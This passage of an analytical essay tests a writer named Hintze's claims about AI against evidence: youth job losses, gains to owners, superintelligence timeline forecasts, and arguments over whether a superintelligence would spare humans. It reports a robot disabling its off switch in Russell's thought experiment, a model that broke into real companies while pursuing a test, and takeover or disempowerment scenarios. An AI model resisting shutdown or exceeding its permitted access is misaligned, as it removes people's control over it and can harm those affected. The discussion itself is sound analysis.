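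A fall in employment below its trend line doesn't show what caused the fall. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes. *Rough time for office workers* (Burning Glass Institute, 2026), a summary from February, also dates the start of the decline in the main office industries to late 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, so AI can hardly have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. It has more than $500 million to spend on training and education, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

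Comparing workers within the same economy gives better evidence. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread job losses in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. A general slowdown should hit both groups of young people, so comparing them accounts for some causes that the trend line doesn't. It doesn't account for causes that hit the exposed occupations harder, as higher interest rates may have done in software.

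*You're (not) Hired*, a study on the US Census Bureau's website, finds a similar pattern in early-career hiring across most sectors. Hiring dropped right after ChatGPT appeared, which is consistent with an effect of AI, though such a fast response is slightly suspicious. One of the study's stricter comparisons suggests that some trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, are more cautious. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge the labour market effects so far to be small and mixed, and note that most firms use AI little or not at all. A small overall effect is compatible with a 19% gap among young workers in exposed jobs, because they are a small part of the workforce. The job market was also bad for anyone looking for a first job. Barr (2026), in *What Will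 Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, put overall job creation in 2025 near zero.

Hintze's examples of people who would lose work to machines were drivers and pilots who already had jobs. The clearest losses so far are among young people whom employers never hired. If AI caused these losses, Hintze was right that machines would move into cognitive work but wrong about who would lose out.

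### Owners and everyone else

Hintze claims that automation makes owners richer and everyone else poorer, and the first part of that claim has much better support than the second. According to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. Their combined value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

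Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, also estimated the boom's effect on the whole economy. He used the Federal Reserve's model to compare an economy with the surge in data centre spending to one without it. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3% because most of the equipment is imported. When the stock market boom is included, which makes shareholders spend more, the gain rises to about 0.6% and unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower. Furman stresses that this is one model and not the definitive truth. If the boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year.

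These figures suggest that building AI has not made everyone else poorer so far, although higher interest rates have held back housing. They aren't a direct test of Hintze's claim, because Furman's simulation covers spending on AI but not the productivity gains from using it (which he considers "debatable and not large") or any jobs that automation removes. Building a data centre can create work for electricians even if the companies that use it stop hiring graduates.

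A more exact test looks at the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Call it *s* before automation and *s′* afterwards, and let *g* be the growth in total income that automation brings. Workers as a group become poorer only if

$$s'(1+g) < s$$

If the labour share falls from 60% to 57%, workers still earn more in total as long as automation raises total income by more than about 5.3%. If automation raises total income by only 0.6%, a fall in the share from 60% to 59.6% is enough to leave them slightly worse off. So if the gains from AI stay small, a small fall in the labour share could make Hintze's claim true.

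Some economists expect the share to fall. FII Institute's *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* (2026) gives the usual argument that AI needs expensive chips and data centres, so their owners could collect much of the gain, especially where AI replaces workers. It also cites a finding that American productivity has grown substantially faster than typical pay since the late 1970s. The institute is a Saudi-backed foundation with an investment arm, so it has no obvious reason to be biased against investors. Brainard (2025), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, thinks capital-led growth can help explain why the economy has recently grown without adding jobs.

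However, workers' share can fall for decades without workers becoming poorer in absolute terms, if their pay rises more slowly than productivity. *You're (not) Hired* likewise reports that earnings growth for early-career workers in the most exposed industries slowed slightly compared with other industries, which is much milder than Hintze's "poorer".

People who own no shares can also gain as consumers. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Noah Smith (2026) rejects the idea that the boom serves only oligarchs, and points to research that found large benefits to consumers from online shopping. Some benefits of this kind, such as time saved or a wider choice of goods, don't appear in wages, but they do little to compensate a 23-year-old who can't get a first office job.

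## Forecasts and arguments about superintelligence

Nobody can yet observe a superintelligence, so any test of Hintze's last fear has to rely on forecasts and arguments. He was fairly relaxed about the timing. He estimated that we had 50 to 250 years, or until between 2067 and 2267, so he wrote, "Fortunately, we need not justify our existence quite yet." That reassurance depends on the 50-year minimum, because a danger that could be 250 years away is not reassuring if it could also be ten years away.

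### Fifty to 250 years

Hintze cited no source for his range, though a good one had appeared two months earlier. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked 352 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. All had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Their combined estimate was a 10% chance within nine years of the 2016 survey and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. Hintze's range begins after 2061 and leaves out the possibility that this happens much sooner.

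Hintze was forecasting a different event, since a machine could be slightly better than people at everything without being far enough ahead to decide their fate. Grace and colleagues asked about that larger lead separately, and the median researcher gave only a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of passing them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, also treated the two events separately. The typical expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later. That puts superintelligence before about 2070 to 2080, so Hintze's earliest date was close to the one a typical expert would have considered most likely.

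Researchers' forecasts barely changed for several years after that. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports a late 2019 survey that gave even odds of human-level AI by 2060. The small group who had also answered the 2016 survey moved their date from 2062 to 2076. The 2022 edition of Grace's survey also gave 2060. In the 2023 edition, which followed the release of ChatGPT and had about four times as many participants, the date for machines beating humans at every task moved up to 2047.

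The most dramatic forecast of late 2026 comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human research team working without AI. AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks is closer to what Hintze meant by superintelligence, and they give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

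Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mostly because of an estimate by METR, the evaluation organisation. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November. The group then projected the trend forward in several ways. Extending recent gains in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave a superhuman researcher by July or September 2027, while extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The group published in a hurry and warns that the modelling may contain errors.

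In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. The two disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which better AIs might find ways to get more out of the same computers, which would produce still better AIs, and so on through many rounds before the gains run out. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

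A panel of experts and experienced forecasters gave a still later median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone grade the AGI 2027 forecast?"). The panel defined AGI as AI that outdoes the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the "AGI 2027" prediction in an investor's annual report, which doesn't define AGI, so it is hard to see how anyone could mark the prediction right or wrong.

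### What a forecast can establish

A survey is good evidence of what researchers believe, but their answers depend heavily on the question. Grace and colleagues asked some of their participants when every occupation, rather than every task, would be fully automatable. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But participants put occupations 122 years away and tasks only 45. The 2023 edition had the same inconsistency, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The occupation question is also the only one in these later surveys and forecasts whose date falls inside Hintze's range. Answers also varied by region. In the earlier survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to beat humans at every task in 30 years, compared with 74 for those from North America.

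The method of combining answers matters as well. Each participant in the 2016 survey gave three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's points, showing the probability that the event would have happened by year *t*, and averaged the curves of all *n* people:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

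A combined forecast of 10% by 2025 could therefore mean that every participant gave a 10% chance, or that a tenth of them were certain and the rest thought it impossible. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

Grace and colleagues reasonably defended asking experts anyway. Nobody can predict single breakthroughs, but long-run progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular, and averaging many guesses is usually more accurate than picking one. Forecasters have sometimes done well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests of AI research skills.

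Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had predicted too slow a pace, including Todd himself. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems. But the AI Futures Project overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to 75%.

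This record is a reason to doubt distant dates, but it doesn't support any particular near one. Doing well on a benchmark falls far short of superintelligence, and forecasts keep changing. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

Nobody can yet show that Hintze's date of 2067 is wrong, but his reassurance fails if there is a serious chance of superintelligence much sooner. Even Erdil, the sceptic in the debate, gives a 10% to 20% chance of superintelligence within three years, which is high enough. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

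### The case for the defence

Hintze never sets out step by step his reasoning about how humanity might persuade a superintelligence to keep it around, but it seems to go like this:

1. A superintelligence will weigh reasons for and against keeping humans.
2. Compassion, or humanity's merits, can sway its decision.
3. Humanity's record counts against it.
4. So people should improve that record while they can.

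Hintze pleads for himself as a good person who may have helped to build the machine. Few other people could claim as much, so this plea differs from his plea for the species. But two of the arguments in his personal plea, that diversity has value in itself and that humanity is too small to matter in such a large universe, apply equally to wicked people. He later adds that saying we embrace diversity is different from doing it, as though people had to earn the benefit of the argument. A varied world would be no less valuable because people were hypocritical about it.

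The third step also has a problem that Hintze doesn't mention. He faults humanity, among other things, for sharing food and medical aid unequally, but a machine that wiped out humanity for this would also kill the people who went without. A compassionate machine would surely notice this, and an indifferent one wouldn't care about the inequality. Humanity's record could be decisive only for an unusual machine that cares a great deal about merit, cares very little about mercy, and is willing to punish everyone together.

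### Goals and the drive to dominate

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a reason to doubt the first step in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American a year before Hintze's essay. He thinks the danger is a machine that becomes extremely good at achieving something other than what people want. His example is a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, and perhaps to get rid of anyone who might interfere. The robot doesn't need to hate humans or have a built-in survival instinct to do this, and whether the people in its way are good or bad makes no difference.

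Hintze might reply that a superintelligence would value more than coffee, perhaps even diversity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think this is unlikely, since most possible minds would not share the human wish for a universe with many kinds of life. Even a machine that accepted Hintze's argument from diversity could have no use for people. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to the book, Soares tells a story in which an engineer is comforted by the thought that AI will value complexity. The AI then destroys all life within reach and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are complex, because no two puppets say the same thing, but nobody is left to watch them.

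The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue against the kind of nightmare Hintze describes. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in the history of violent primates. Intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply them. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, though the males fight each other for dominance in order to mate. AI never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun see no reason why it should have a survival instinct. On their view, a superintelligence would not be considering whether to keep humans, so Hintze would not have to argue for their survival.

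Their reassurance applies better to most AI than to Hintze's, which does go through selection. A researcher who chooses what to reward can avoid rewarding aggression, but can't assume that evolution has had no chance to produce it.

Russell's example of the coffee robot is also a direct answer to Zador and LeCun, since the robot resists being switched off without any survival instinct. They write that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. Russell would probably agree, but he worries about how well people set those goals. The hacking incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 fit his account better than theirs. The model broke into real companies while apparently trying to finish a test, and it showed no sign of wanting to rule anyone. This is still far short of resisting human control in order to survive, so Zador and LeCun could fairly answer that the incidents were accidents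 of the kind they had warned about, in which AI fails in an important application.

### The price of sparing humans

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a superintelligence that cared about people only a little might still let them survive. Humans mostly drive species towards extinction when preserving them would take a lot of effort or resources, and mistreat farm animals because they benefit from it. A mature superintelligence would gain nothing from exploiting people, and could keep them alive and comfortable using a tiny fraction of its resources. Training on human writing might give it at least enough concern to do so, comparable to most people's reluctance to let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out when saving it was easy and safe. In this scenario, humanity would still permanently lose power over its future.

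Readers of the essay raised good objections. One repeats Yudkowsky's analogy about a machine that surrounds the Sun with solar panels. Leaving a gap for Earth would lose the machine only roughly one two-billionth of the Sun's light, but billionaires don't hand a stranger the same share of their fortune (about $90 out of $200 billion) just because they wouldn't miss it. Hintze replies that rich people do give to causes that stand out, and that humanity would stand out more than any single stranger. Another reader worries that in the early years, a machine in a hurry might want to turn the living world into computers before it had spread anywhere else. Hintze accepts that the argument needs the machine to care at least slightly.

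This is also the best way to make sense of Hintze's remark that the universe is so "ridiculously large" that humanity's existence probably doesn't matter. Let *v* be the value that the machine places on human survival, *r* the resources that humans use, and *R* all the resources it can reach. If *U(x)* is what *x* resources are worth to it, the machine will spare people when

$$v > U(R) - U(R - r)$$

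If the machine values each extra star as much as the last, so that *U(x) = x*, the right-hand side is *r* and the size of the universe makes no difference. If extra resources matter less as it gets more of them, as with *U(x) = log x*, the right-hand side is about *r/R*, which is tiny in a large universe. Hintze's remark works in humanity's favour only in the second case, and only if *v* is above zero. If "doesn't matter at all" means that *v* is zero, the machine has no reason to give up even a trivial amount of resources to spare people. It might leave them alone out of indifference, but builders who are indifferent to ants still pour concrete over their nests. People also live where the machine would start, so empty distant galaxies may not help them.

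Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed in 2025 that developers build something like maternal care into AI. This would make *v* very large in the inequality above. The proposal closely resembles Hintze's idea of breeding machines for empathy, but people wouldn't have to deserve the machine's care, just as a baby doesn't have to deserve its mother's. However, a mother usually cares this way for her own child, so developers would have to make sure that the machine's care extended to all of humanity.

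### Guardians and successors

An AI devoted to protecting people could still fail them. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines the memoirs of humans whose purpose is to serve ants. In the first, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they can't help when the colonies start dying. In the next, they enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on vast farms and release them near the ants. In a later memoir, they understand a deadly fungus but can't use an antifungal, because they may act only in ways that ants could recognise. In another, they may do anything except alter the anthills, and they fill the galaxy with laboratories to defend ants that don't know what a planet is. In the last, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and engineers act on its conclusion by sending some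 ants off at nearly the speed of light.

Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligence may have options that people cannot imagine, so human wishes give it little guidance about them. The comparison assumes an enormous gap between people and a superintelligence, though people can at least describe what they want and ask questions. Conitzer considers whether, with enough help, they could follow a superintelligence's reasoning, but he isn't convinced, since there may be important things that human brains can't grasp.

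Conitzer also considers whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence is more likely than people to discover them, which would make it the competent judge that Hintze's trial requires. But Conitzer asks whether people would accept its verdict if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

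Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, is less troubled than Hintze by the prospect of humans being replaced. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him asking whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone. Humans succeeded earlier species, he says, and it is arrogant to think that their own form should last forever. This challenges Hintze's assumption that humanity should look for a way to stay. Sutton has a point about permanence, but one species can replace another over many generations without anyone killing the people now alive. Yudkowsky and Soares would like humanity to build minds greater than its own one day. They object to the killing, and they also doubt that a hastily built successor would be conscious or create anything worth having. If they are wrong about the successor, Sutton's future looks better, but their objection to the killing still stands.

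Good behaviour may still be useful, though not as a defence of humanity. Russell proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people value and learn it by watching what they choose. Such a machine would let people switch it off, because it would infer from their attempt that it was about to do something they didn't want. Human conduct matters under this design because a machine that observes cruelty might wrongly infer that people value it. Russell admits that people are often irrational and weak-willed, and that some are evil and machines should neither help nor copy them. The machine would therefore need a way to tell which people to learn from.
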